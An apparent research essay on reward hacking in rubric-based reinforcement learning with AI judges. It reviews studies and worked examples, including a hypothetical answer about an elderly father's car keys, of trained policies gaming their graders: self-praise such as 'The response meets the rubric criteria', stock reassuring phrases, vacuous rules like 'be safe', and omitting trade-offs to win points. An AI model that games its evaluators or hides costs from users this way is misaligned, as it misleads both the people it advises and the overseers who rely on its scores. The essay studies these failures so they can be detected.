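The most obvious candidate is a bonus for compliance cues. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as

$$J=r_{\text{true}}+B+\epsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the answer, $B$ collects the judge's biases (it isn't answer B) and $\epsilon$ is noise. A phrase about honouring autonomy would raise the bias term and leave quality alone. Policies can certainly learn to collect such a bonus, as they did in six of the eight settings where these researchers planted one. It is still a hypothesis that ordinary judges pay a bonus for moral phrases in particular. The best evidence so far is anecdotal, such as o3 giving a homeschool curriculum credit for mentioning a "well-rounded education".

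A second candidate is a penalty for candour. On the invented rubric, A lost its three points for autonomy because its own admission is the clearest evidence in either answer that the plan overrides the father's wishes. B takes the keys too, but says nothing as explicit. An honest answer states its own faults, so a judge that looks for evidence in the text will find them. Conversely, judges missed what was left out of Fox and colleagues' clinical notes.

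Nobody appears to have measured this penalty directly. The nearest evidence is about answers that express uncertainty. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on factual and mathematical questions by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer. Adding this hedge to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy in preferring it to a wrong one by 22.6 percent on average. When both answers were wrong, every model preferred the unhedged one, although that is where a hedge is most appropriate.

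Reward models seem to penalise hedged answers because of the wording itself. Fein and colleagues found the direction in each model's internal activations that separated hedged answers from direct ones. When they removed it, the penalty shrank, while average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1 percent.

An earlier benchmark, *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), found the same bias in general-purpose models prompted to act as judges. Llama-3 8B accepted 95.0 percent of GPT-4's correct answers in their plain form, but only 47.8 percent when phrases such as "I'm not sure" were added. Llama-3 70B accepted 94.8 and 91.8 percent. Human judges went by whether the answer was correct. These models are old, and the trend suggests that a large current judge might barely react to such phrases. But the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested have at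 most about 8 billion parameters, and one of them led a public leaderboard, so a developer who chose the top scorer could easily end up with a judge that has this bias.

*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) is closer to everyday advice because its judges scored answers to interview questions. Llama-3.3 70B gave a 2 to a candidate who would "try to find a balance" between speed and accuracy by getting the solution right first. The paper attributes the low score to the tentative phrasing, but the judge's explanation was that the answer was too general, which is a fair complaint about a one-sentence answer.

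The daughter's question also differs from all these experiments. "I'm not sure" means that the answer may be wrong, whereas "This overrides his wishes" is true, useful to her, and can be said with complete confidence. A judge could easily penalise the first but not the second. Some judges may even reward the second. When Zhu and Lazar asked models to write criteria for moral dilemmas, hundreds of those criteria called for a balanced framing. Judges could therefore favour or penalise such statements, and developers would have to measure this for each judge.

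The third candidate is answer length. A sentence about what the father loses takes up room that the policy could use for things that earn points. A hard limit would rarely matter here. Liu and colleagues capped answers at 2,048 tokens, far more than the daughter needs. A judge that marks down long answers would have more effect, and there is some evidence that such judges exist. Fein and colleagues had a model pad out correct solutions to school maths problems from an average of 171 words to 477. Several newer reward models then chose the correct solution less often, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for an earlier preference for long answers, which an older model in the same test did show.

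I would not put much weight on the length effect, if one may judge from how inconsistent it is.

Unlike padding, a stated drawback adds information. On a more varied set of prompts, one of those newer models still tended to score longer answers higher, with a correlation of 0.267 between length and score.

These effects could add up, and a lead of 0.04 from each would take B past the break-even point of 0.11. B could also gain even if the judge doesn't react to candour. The matched pairs that define a conflict-insensitive judge differ only in the stated drawback, but a policy's own answers differ in many ways. If its candid answers also tend to be clumsier or less warm, training will make them rarer.

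### How a small lead becomes a large update

The odds formula describes where training would end up if it ran to completion. Many current systems move in that direction using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, often eight, and the judge scores them all. Each answer then gets an *advantage*, which sets how strongly the update pushes its probability up or down:

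$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

Suppose four answers like B score 0.90 and four like A score 0.88. The mean is 0.89 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so each B gets an advantage of +1 and each A gets −1. If the scores were 0.9 and 0.1 instead, the mean would be 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.4, but the advantages would still be +1 and −1. A slight preference for B therefore produces updates as large as an overwhelming one would. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two answers in the group, the advantages depend only on the sign of the difference between their scores.

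Dividing the scores by their standard deviation also weakens the KL penalty, because it changes the balance between the scores and the penalty just as multiplying $\beta$ by that standard deviation would. With a standard deviation of 0.01, a $\beta$ of 0.1 acts like one of 0.001. A lead of 0.02 is then twenty times the effective $\beta$, so the calculation for small leads, in which 0.02 would multiply the odds by only 1.22, no longer applies.

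A conflict-insensitive judge is much more likely to produce near-ties than exact ties. If all eight scores in a group are identical, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. But Liu and colleagues averaged the possible scores from 0 to 9, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, to get a more discriminating reward than a single whole-number score. A judge whose most likely score is 8 for both answers can still assign slightly more probability to 9 for B than for A, which makes their rewards differ.

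Training pushes hardest on rare answers. *CONCUR* (2026) describes a group of eight correct answers that tie on the main score, with one trailing the other seven on a secondary score. The secondary score alone then decides the ranking, and the trailing answer gets an advantage of about −2.47 however small the shortfall is (using the sample standard deviation, which would also change the ±1 above to ±0.94). If every answer to the daughter gives the same sound advice and earns full marks for it, a phrase about autonomy could decide the ranking in the same way.

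Experiments on other tasks show how much damage this amplification can do. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) gave agents in simulated household tasks a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. In groups where every attempt failed, this reward was the main thing that varied. Runs with the extra reward weighted at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 all collapsed to success rates of 1 percent or less. Elsewhere in the study, collapsed agents predicted their observations almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored performance to the level of training without the extra reward. This is a preprint by one independent researcher, and the reward came from a fixed rule instead of an AI judge, but the amplification is arithmetic, so it doesn't depend on where the score comes from.

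Training doesn't always go this badly. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) studied recommendation lists whose reward was the share of people who had named an item. One person's vote out of 40 could earn the same advantage as a unanimous choice. The paper describes this amplification as a worst case. One training run diverged, but another, which used a different model and controlled for length, went normally.

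*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares how three common methods treat the standard deviation. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO doesn't, and DAPO discards groups in which it is zero. Without the division, the advantages in the 0.90 and 0.88 example would be ±0.01, forty times smaller than in the 0.9 and 0.1 example. DAPO's rule would keep this near-tie because its standard deviation is 0.01, not zero. *StructReward* (2026) uses a slightly stricter rule, skipping any group whose standard deviation is below 0.0001, but that would keep the near-tie too.

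There are good reasons to keep the division. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) notes that it makes training more stable, although it gives more weight to prompts on which scores barely vary. A small difference in scores can also reflect a real difference in quality. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) stretches narrow score ranges because, under some measures of text similarity, an answer with one mistake and an answer with ten can both score above 0.9. But the division amplifies a small bonus for a phrase in the same way as a small but genuine difference in quality.

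### When noise drowns the lead

A lead of 0.02 only matters if it stands out from the judge's random variation. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, give a formula for this. For an answer one standard deviation from its group's mean, the chance that its advantage has the right sign is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{\text{SNR}}}{\sqrt{1-1/G}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $G$ is the group size and SNR is the variance of the underlying scores divided by the variance of the noise. "Right" here means only that it matches the judge's underlying lean, which may itself be mistaken.

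The study also measured how much current judges' scores change when a plan is reworded. It used 60 travel plans for groups of people with competing wishes, each reworded 55 times without changing its substance. Three judges, Qwen3.5-Plus, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored every version. For plans of medium or high quality, the variance across rewordings averaged 0.59 for groups of two and 1.10 for groups of eight. If the scores ran from 1 to 10, as they did elsewhere in the study, these variances correspond to standard deviations of about 0.09 and 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

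With that much noise, an answer like B that leads by 0.02 in a group of eight would score above average only 54 or 55 percent of the time. An answer that leads by 0.2 would do so 82 to 90 percent of the time. Noise also undoes most of the amplification, because it increases the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. At the lower noise level, B's average advantage falls from 1 to about 0.12.

That slows the shift towards B but may not prevent it. Out of 1,000 answers like B, training would push about 550 up and 450 down, and the difference of 100 is about three times what chance alone would typically produce. Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps with a batch size of 1,024, or more than a million answers, though only a small share of them would involve a conflict between principles.

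Treating this variation as random also understates the judge's weakness. Gemini-3-Flash gave identical plans the same score every time, so its variation came entirely from the wording, which the policy controls. If one way of presenting a plan reliably scores higher, training can teach the policy to use it. As more people were involved, the effects that grew most came from changes to how the plan discussed those people, such as the order in which it covered them or where it put the evidence. These changes are quite close to the difference between A and B, although these were travel plans and the rewordings didn't hide anybody's loss.

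Zheng and colleagues trace part of the variation to shifts in the weight the judge gives different people. Suppose a plan for the father scores 0.9 on safety and 0.3 on autonomy. If the judge moves 0.05 of its weight from autonomy to safety, the plan's overall score rises by $0.05\times(0.9-0.3)=0.03$, which is more than the lead of 0.02. The same shift would change nothing if the plan served both principles equally well, so unstable weights matter most when a plan serves one principle much better than the other.

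### Older theories of what a reward leaves out

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied a similar problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). They considered a worker who divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Paying for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others, so the best contract may pay a flat wage. In their well-known example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores neglects whatever the tests don't cover.

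The result depends on the tasks competing for the worker's effort. A policy doesn't need to save effort, but the statements in its answer can compete in much the same way. An answer can't sensibly claim that a plan honours the father's autonomy and also admit that it overrides his wishes, so rewarding the claim discourages the admission. Other cues compete less with candour. An answer can say "I know how much his independence means to you both" and also state plainly that he will lose it, so rewarding that sentence need not make the policy less candid.

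*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a person who cares about many attributes of the world and an AI system whose reward includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so increasing some attributes can require reducing others. Under certain conditions, continuing to increase the reward drives the missing attributes to their minimum and leaves the person worse off than before.

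Two of the model's assumptions fit poorly here. A sentence about the father's loss takes up little of an answer, so competition for space is weak, and a KL penalty or an early end to training stops the process well short of the extreme. The model therefore gives good reason to expect candour to decline where it competes with something the judge rewards, but much weaker reason to expect it to vanish.

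*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model as a stand-in for true quality and trained smaller ones to imitate it. When a policy was optimised against a small model, its score from that model kept rising, while its score from the large model rose at first and then fell. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with newer models, using gpt-oss-120b as the standard and training smaller Qwen3 judges on its scores. When the judges scored without first reasoning, policies trained against them earned increasingly high rewards but eventually received lower scores from gpt-oss-120b.

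Overoptimisation of this kind takes time, because the policy has to reach answers that the smaller judge gets wrong. A judge that favours B already gets ordinary answers wrong, so the problem could begin with the first update. It could also go unnoticed, because the standard's score falls only if the standard detects what is missing. If gpt-oss-120b also took B's phrase at face value, both scores would rise together.

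### Omission without intent

The policy can learn this behaviour without aiming to mislead anyone. The odds formula contains old probabilities, scores and a constant, with no term for beliefs or aims. If answers that omit the father's loss score slightly higher, training makes them more common, whether or not anything in the policy represents that the loss was left out.

*The Polite Liar* (2025), a philosophical essay, explains overconfidence in this way, arguing that models assert things confidently because raters reward what looks like knowledge and penalise admissions of doubt. The claim about raters is less certain than the essay suggests, because the human judges in the 2024 benchmark did not penalise hedging. But those judges were checking factual answers rather than choosing the more appealing of two replies.

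The omission can do harm even though it is unintentional. The daughter who reads answer B may tell her father that the plan respects his independence, and he will know that it doesn't.

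## What signs of compliance have policies learned to display?

Answer B and its phrase about honouring the father's autonomy are invented, but real policies have learned to write text that serves the same purpose. An early published case comes from Constitutional AI.

### Comfort for everyone

When Bai and colleagues trained their policies for too long, some replies to harmful prompts became overly harsh. The policies could also add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to red-team prompts, which are meant to provoke harmful answers. In one example, someone asks whether white people are superior to other races. The policy correctly replies that the idea is false and harmful. It then adds reassurances that would fit in a reply to almost any hostile message, saying that it is normal to wonder, that the person is worthy as they are, and that it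 is there to listen.

Bai and colleagues don't trace the phrase to a particular principle, but one plausible source is the principle that asked the judge to choose what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. Telling people they are valued sounds friendly whatever else the reply contains. The preference model also scores one answer at a time, so its input couldn't show that the policy was writing the same sentence to everyone.

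The remedies included rewording the principles and drawing from all 16 of them. When the judge reasoned before answering, another remedy was to clamp its probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent; clamping them to between 20 and 80 percent helped only slightly. When the judge answered without reasoning, using its probabilities as labels worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1.

Clamping the judge's probabilities weakens the policy's incentive to write the comforting phrase but doesn't remove it. Suppose the judge always prefers the reply with the phrase and is 99 percent sure. The preference model then learns to score that reply higher by $\ln(0.99/0.01)$, or about 4.6. A cap of 80 percent shrinks the lead to $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, about 1.4, and a cap of 60 percent shrinks it to $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.4, but the reply with the phrase still wins every comparison. Bai and colleagues judged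 the remedies by reading the results and don't report how often the phrase appeared with or without them.

The same policies were almost never evasive, and in this respect AI feedback did better than the human labels it replaced. An earlier Anthropic assistant, trained on human labels for harmlessness, often gave canned replies such as "I can't answer that" because crowdworkers had rewarded them. For the new comparisons, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer a reply that explained its objections over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The policy trained on the older human labels did worse in these comparisons late in training, and Bai and colleagues suspect this was because it was becoming more evasive.

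An answer can engage fully with a question and still hide a trade-off, though, as answer B does.

### Answers that vouch for themselves

A policy graded against a rubric can display compliance more directly, by announcing that it has met the criteria. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. The reward was 1 if the answer met every criterion in the rubric and 0 otherwise. Early in the experiments, the policy began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" and "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!"

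A sentence of self-praise probably helps a policy a great deal when the reward is all-or-nothing. An answer that meets nine of ten criteria gets no reward, but the self-praise might persuade the judge that the answer also meets the tenth, even if the policy hasn't identified which criterion is missing.

He and colleagues responded by training the judge on verdicts by human experts and adding two criteria to every rubric. The training raised the judge's agreement with experts on new answers from 0.515 to 0.728 on the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect. The first criterion was that the answer be free of odd artifacts such as long self-evaluations, and the second was that its last sentence be complete. They report that the two criteria fully solved the problem, and that self-praise or overlong answers returned when they removed the criteria. Removing them is a good test of whether they were responsible,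 but He and colleagues give no counts for the result.

In the paper on planted biases, Wang and colleagues also list self-praise and a flattering tone among the failures of earlier rubric-trained systems. Their sources include *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), by Huang, Zhuang and colleagues. Shan and Shao add that a stock disclaimer can satisfy a rubric's safety criteria.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, trained small policies to answer science questions. The judge, Qwen3-32B, marked each rubric criterion true or false for every answer, without explanation. One policy first learned to imitate finished answers from a larger model that had seen the rubric, then went through reinforcement learning. After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged 75.2 percent of its answers for statements that mentioned the rubric or vouched for the answer's correctness, structure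 or length.

One question asked for a derivation of a Boltzmann distribution with a limit on how close together particles can be. The policy wrote that its answer presented the combinatorial count, derived the distribution and ran to at least 7,000 words, and it finished with "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave this answer full marks. Another policy's answer to the same question contained actual formulas and scored 0.648.

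Wang, Shi and colleagues then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers with an added instruction not to give credit for mere claims. The first policy's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Only the flagged answers' scores changed, so those answers lost about 0.57 on average. Qwen3-32B could therefore tell a claim from a derivation well enough when instructed to, but its original instructions didn't include this.

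The policy that wrote actual formulas rarely showed this habit, even though it was trained with the same easily fooled judge and the same rubrics. Its preparation for reinforcement learning was different, because it learned to match the larger model's word-by-word probabilities on its own drafts instead of copying finished answers. The keyword search flagged 1.7 percent of its answers, and regrading barely changed its score, from 0.894 to 0.889.

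Wang, Shi and colleagues think the difference may come from the finished answers. The larger model was told to maximise its rubric score, so its answers may have mixed real content with claims of compliance, even though it was also told not to mention the rubric. A policy that copied both would then earn credit from the claims alone. This explanation fits the odds formula, since training multiplies whatever the starting policy already writes, but they haven't shown it directly. In a separate run without the instruction to maximise the score, the policy learned instead to write outlines that earned credit for content they didn't contain.

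The collapse to 0.404 is also probably not typical of the recipe. In the paper's main comparison, policies that had started by copying finished answers scored 0.682 and 0.815 on the same dataset. A different judge graded them and had to quote evidence for criteria about content.

Requiring the judge to quote supporting text works well when a rubric asks for a derivation, because the judge has to find one in the answer. It may work less well for moral criteria. If a rubric asks whether the plan respects the father's autonomy, the judge can quote "honours his autonomy" from answer B, although that phrase only asserts that the plan does so. A judge might also favour an answer that names each relevant principle, because it can tick off each name, but this is only a suspicion.

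### Rules that forbid nothing

A policy can also satisfy a judge by stating a principle so general that nothing violates it. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) ran into this in *Self-CTRL* while training a model to describe its own behaviour accurately. They asked Llama-3.1-8B how it handles a type of request, such as those that could elicit hate speech, and separately gave it a request of that type. A judge then scored whether the response complied with the stated rule. One version, called explanation training, was supposed to change only the model's stated rules.

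When Pres and colleagues used a simple method to optimise for consistency, the model often ended up giving "be safe" as its rule for every situation. They write that such rules sounded reasonable but were too underspecified to constrain behaviour. The rule may be accurate, given whatever the model counts as safe, but nobody could use it to predict which requests the model would refuse.

The model's account of itself drifted here. The advice it gave users is a separate matter, so this isn't a case of a policy hiding trade-offs. But the reward had a familiar weakness, because it favoured agreement between a principle and a response, and the easiest way to agree with everything is to say very little. "Honours his autonomy", for example, could describe either a plan to take the father's keys or a plan to let him keep them.

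To fix this, Pres and colleagues sorted requests into ten types that didn't overlap, so that one rule couldn't cover them all. They then told the model to give concrete, testable criteria: what it won't write, what it will, and under which conditions. They also replaced the single judge with eight. Four were each told to interpret rules in the spirit of one outlook (utilitarianism, deontology, virtue ethics or care ethics), and the other four were each told to reject one of them. The judges were meant to disagree about vague rules but not precise ones. All eight were the same Llama model with different prompts, so they could still share blind spots.

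The rules did become much more informative. Pres and colleagues had Gemini read each rule and write one request that the model should refuse under that rule and one that it should answer. Before explanation training, the model refused 36 percent of the requests it should have refused. Afterward, it refused 92 percent of such requests and answered 99 percent of those it should have answered.

Some of the new rules are odd, however. In one example, a user wants help screening university applicants, including a note of which minority candidates might struggle with the university's "traditional values". The untrained model had a rule against promoting discrimination but offered to help anyway, and none of the eight judges found this consistent. After explanation training, the model's rule for this type of request instead prohibited instructions for suicide, recipes for explosives and the addresses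 of public figures. The model still asked for the applicants' statements, with a caveat that cultural fit is hard to assess, and all eight judges found this consistent.

The judges were supposed to answer no if the rule addressed a different topic from the request, but all eight missed the mismatch. The demand for specific criteria had produced a specific but off-topic rule. Two of the other three printed examples have the same flaw, though Pres and colleagues chose which examples to print, so they don't show how often this happens. A judge that demands a concrete statement of what is lost could similarly accept an answer to the daughter such as "He may have to get used to the bus timetable," which is concrete but leaves out nearly everything that matters.

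They also tried the method on Qwen3-8B, which rarely refuses anything, so the training requests hardly ever tested the refusing side of a rule. A vague rule can then score as well as a precise one because both fit everything the model does. By the same reasoning, test cases that never set safety against autonomy can't show whether a judge looks for respect or only for the word "respect"; that takes a case where respecting the father would mean giving something up.

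### Planting a cue on purpose

In most of these cases researchers noticed a habit and had to guess what the judge was paying for. Wang and colleagues avoided the guesswork by adding a known bonus to the reward, in a test environment they call CHERRL:

$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{clean}}+0.5\,b$$

Here $J_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary rubric score between 0 and 1, and $b$ is 1 if the answer contains a chosen cue and 0 if it doesn't. Qwen3.5-27B supplied both numbers, in separate roles. The researchers trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, on the sum using GRPO and tracked the clean score separately.

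The researchers tried four cues, one per training run. The *lexical* cue was a favoured expression, which was "empower" in one run and closings such as "feel free to ask" in another. The *tone* cue was a blessing or a warm, reassuring ending. The *self-praise* cue was explicit praise of the answer within the answer itself, and the *format* cue was a fixed three-part structure. Each cue was used in one run on VerInstruct, a dataset of instruction-following tasks, and one on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations.

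In six of the eight runs, the biased score kept rising while the clean score stalled or fell. Wang and colleagues dated the start of the hacking to the first step at which the average biased score exceeded the clean score by a set margin and the cue appeared in a set share of the top-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most common result. The choice of thresholds hardly mattered for most runs, but for the format cue on VerInstruct, the start ranged from step 301 to step 443.

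The table's last column gives the trained policy's score on a benchmark for the same kind of task, HealthBench for the medical runs and IFBench for the instruction-following runs.

| Dataset | Cue that earned the bonus | Hacking starts at step | Odds ratio | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Untrained model | – | – | 42.8 |
| HealthBench | No bonus | – | – | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
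| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench | Format | never | – | – |
| VerInstruct | Untrained model | – | – | 31.7 |
| VerInstruct | No bonus | – | – | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | never | – | – |

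All six hacked policies did worse than the policy trained without a bonus. Self-praise lowered performance the most even though it appeared last, and both policies that learned it ended well below the untrained model. The two policies that learned lexical and tone cues on HealthBench were harmed less and kept a small part of the gain from ordinary training.

The damage didn't always show up in other tests. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that an AI judge scores, the self-praising policy from VerInstruct scored 10.5, while the policy trained without a bonus scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that some of these habits suit the benchmark's judge. The scores are all low and close together, so the difference could also be noise.

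### Why some cues appear early

Wang and colleagues explain the timing with the odds ratios in the table. They took the answers from the first 60 steps, before any hacking, and counted an answer as successful if its clean score was above 0.5. They divided the odds that a successful answer contained the cue by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. A ratio above 1 means the cue tends to accompany successful answers, and a ratio below 1 means it tends to accompany unsuccessful ones.

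In both datasets, hacking starts later as the odds ratio falls, without exception. The proposed explanation is that if ordinary training already favours answers that contain a cue, the cue becomes more common and the policy soon finds the bonus. But with only three hacked runs per dataset, this order would appear in both by chance about once in 36 tries.

Wang and colleagues say the relationship also holds for other bonus sizes, but their figures don't support this. They repeated the format run on VerInstruct and the lexical run on HealthBench with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. At both sizes, the format cue had the higher odds ratio (0.88 against 0.79, then 0.95 against 0.87), so it should have appeared first. It appeared much later, at steps 316 and 262, compared with 133 and 70 for the lexical cue. The difference in datasets may explain the mismatch, but then only the three runs within each dataset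 can be compared as evidence.

A simpler explanation is that training finds the cues the policy already writes often. GRPO can't reward a cue until at least one answer in a group contains it. A group of eight will include the cue about 57 percent of the time if one answer in ten has it, but less than 1 percent of the time if one in a thousand does. Wang and colleagues use rarity to explain the two runs that never went wrong. The tone cue, a warm closing, is normal in a reply about someone's health and strange in a reply to a formatting exercise. The policy began exploiting it at step 68 in the first case and never did in the second.

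The size of the bonus mattered less than one might expect. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 brought the lexical cue forward from step 133 to step 70, and the format cue only from step 316 to step 262. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which may cancel much of the difference. Once the policy had found a cue, how fast the cue spread seemed to depend mainly on how easy it was to write. With the usual bonus of 0.5, the lexical cue on HealthBench went from 20 to 60 percent of the top-scoring answers in 18 steps, while the format cue took 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 percent. When Wang and colleagues directly asked Qwen3-4B for each cue, it produced the format cue 66 percent of the time and each of the other three at least 95 percent of the time.

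Both explanations for the timing predict that a policy will pick up familiar compliance cues before blunter ones. Careful advice about ageing parents often mentions dignity, wishes and independence, so a policy will already use such phrases often, and often in good answers. They are also short and easy to produce. If a judge rewards these phrases, the policy should learn to exploit that early. A blunter display, such as an announcement that the answer satisfies every principle, should take much longer to appear. A developer who watches only for blunt displays could therefore notice the problem hundreds of steps after it starts.

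This goes beyond what CHERRL tested. None of its cues was strongly tied to good answers. The highest odds ratio was 1.09, and a phrase like "honours his autonomy" might well exceed that. The bonus was also large, at half of a perfect score even at the usual setting, while an ordinary judge's bias toward a phrase might add a few hundredths. Random variation in the judge's scores could hide a bias that small for a long time.

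"Clean" also means only that nobody had added a bonus to the score. Two of the researchers marked a sample of answers by hand and differed from the clean judge by 0.095 on average, which is good agreement for an overall score. But that judge was still an AI model, Qwen3.5-27B, and if it took phrases about autonomy at face value, CHERRL would record the resulting points as quality.

Wang and colleagues also did not test conflicts between principles. A policy could add their cues to an answer without taking anything out, so it could earn the bonus and still be frank, whereas a phrase like "honours his autonomy" competes with candour. Their environment would be well suited to testing this conflict, by giving a bonus for phrases about respect and counting, at each step, the answers that still tell the daughter what her father would lose.

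## What happens when a judge gives full credit for half a requirement?

In CHERRL, Wang and colleagues had to add a bonus to the score before their policies learned to exploit a phrase, but a rubric can reward such a phrase without one. Suppose a criterion asks an answer to weigh the father's autonomy against other people's safety. If the judge passes an answer that mentions both without weighing them, the phrase earns full marks, and the usual way of adding up marks doesn't correct the mistake.

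### Adding up the points

According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), adding or averaging the judge's scores is still the default way to turn a rubric into a reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses the weighted sum that Shan and Shao describe, divided by the total weight so that rewards are comparable between long and short rubrics. Each criterion met adds its share of the total weight, whatever the judge decides about the others. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) objects that this treats a rubric as an unordered checklist and ignores how its criteria depend on each other. For example, the criterion "explains why safety should prevail" makes little sense for an answer that never admits that autonomy lost, but the formula would still award the points if the judge marked it as met.

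Suppose a new rubric for the daughter's question gives five points for protecting safety and five for respecting the father's autonomy, and the judge awards full points for each principle an answer mentions. Answer A discusses the danger and the father's wishes, so it gets 10 out of 10. Answer B, which "honours his autonomy while keeping everyone safe", also gets 10, and so does answer C, with its stock sentence about a difficult balance. An extra reward for meeting both criteria together wouldn't separate the answers, because the judge already counts all three as meeting both.

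If a third criterion, "states what is given up", is worth three points, A gets 13 out of 13, while B and C get 10. In the earlier calculation, $\beta$ was 0.1 and the starting policy wrote one answer like B for every three like A. With those values, A's lead of 3/13 would cut B's share from 25 percent to about 3 percent.

But the judge has to apply the new criterion correctly. It is easy to infer that a man without car keys loses some independence, so a judge might credit answer B with stating that loss and give it 13 as well. Suppose the judge makes this mistake for half of the ways the policy words B. B's share then falls only to about 15 percent, and roughly nine in ten of the remaining B answers use a wording that the judge wrongly credits, because training has mostly removed the wordings in which the judge notices the omission.

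A judge that gives partial scores can weaken the criterion less visibly. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* points out that a judge may correctly score satisfied criteria above unsatisfied ones but by different margins, so equally weighted criteria contribute unequal gains. If stating what is given up is worth three points, and the judge scores A at 0.9 and B at 0.6 on it, A leads by 0.9 points instead of three.

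Overlapping criteria can erase the lead. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives an example with two answers about longer hours. One explains both the benefits and the drawbacks. The other is less informative but scores higher because its recommendation satisfies three criteria that require much the same thing. A rubric that listed the father's dignity and independence separately from his autonomy could similarly reward B three times for one phrase.

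### How often the credit is wrong

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured how much of a policy's new credit is undeserved. They trained the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. Every prompt had its own rubric. In each subject, GPT-4o-mini judged one run and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B judged the other.

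A panel of three frontier models that took no part in training, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, rescored the policies' answers. The panel used the same rubrics and formula as the training judges, so any gap between the panel's scores and the training judges' scores came from different verdicts on the same criteria.

On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9 percent of medical criteria and 75.8 percent of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1 percent in both subjects. GPT-4o-mini was too generous, especially in science, where it wrongly credited 19.8 percent of the criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4 percent.

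Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues picked out the criteria that the judge credited now but had not credited at the previous check. The *exploitation rate* is the weighted share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

$N$ is 1 if the criterion is newly credited and 0 otherwise, $J$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it and 0 otherwise, and the sums run over all criteria and prompts. If the judge newly credits an answer with five points for safety and three for stating what is given up, and the panel unanimously rejects only the three-point criterion, the rate is 3/8, or 37.5 percent.

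With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With GPT-OSS-120B it showed no upward trend, staying between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run under GPT-4o-mini with larger policies, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points.

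The rate is a share of new credit, so it can rise because real improvements run out, even if the policy isn't exploiting the judge any faster. That seems to have happened in the medical run under GPT-4o-mini, where the panel's score climbed from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 steps and then levelled off, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising. The policy did improve at first, but its later gains were mostly points that the panel wouldn't have given.

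Results on HealthBench, which has its own rubrics, support this. The same policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained under GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and kept nearly all of its gain. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign, the *self-internalization gap*, which they compute from the policy's own probabilities without a panel.

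The figures for the stronger judge are harder to interpret, because the panel may not be more accurate than GPT-OSS-120B. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with medical and science experts using macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives pass and fail verdicts equal weight. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. Requiring all three panel members to agree didn't raise the score. An expert might therefore also have given some of the credit that counts as exploitation under GPT-OSS-120B.

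### Where the judges went wrong

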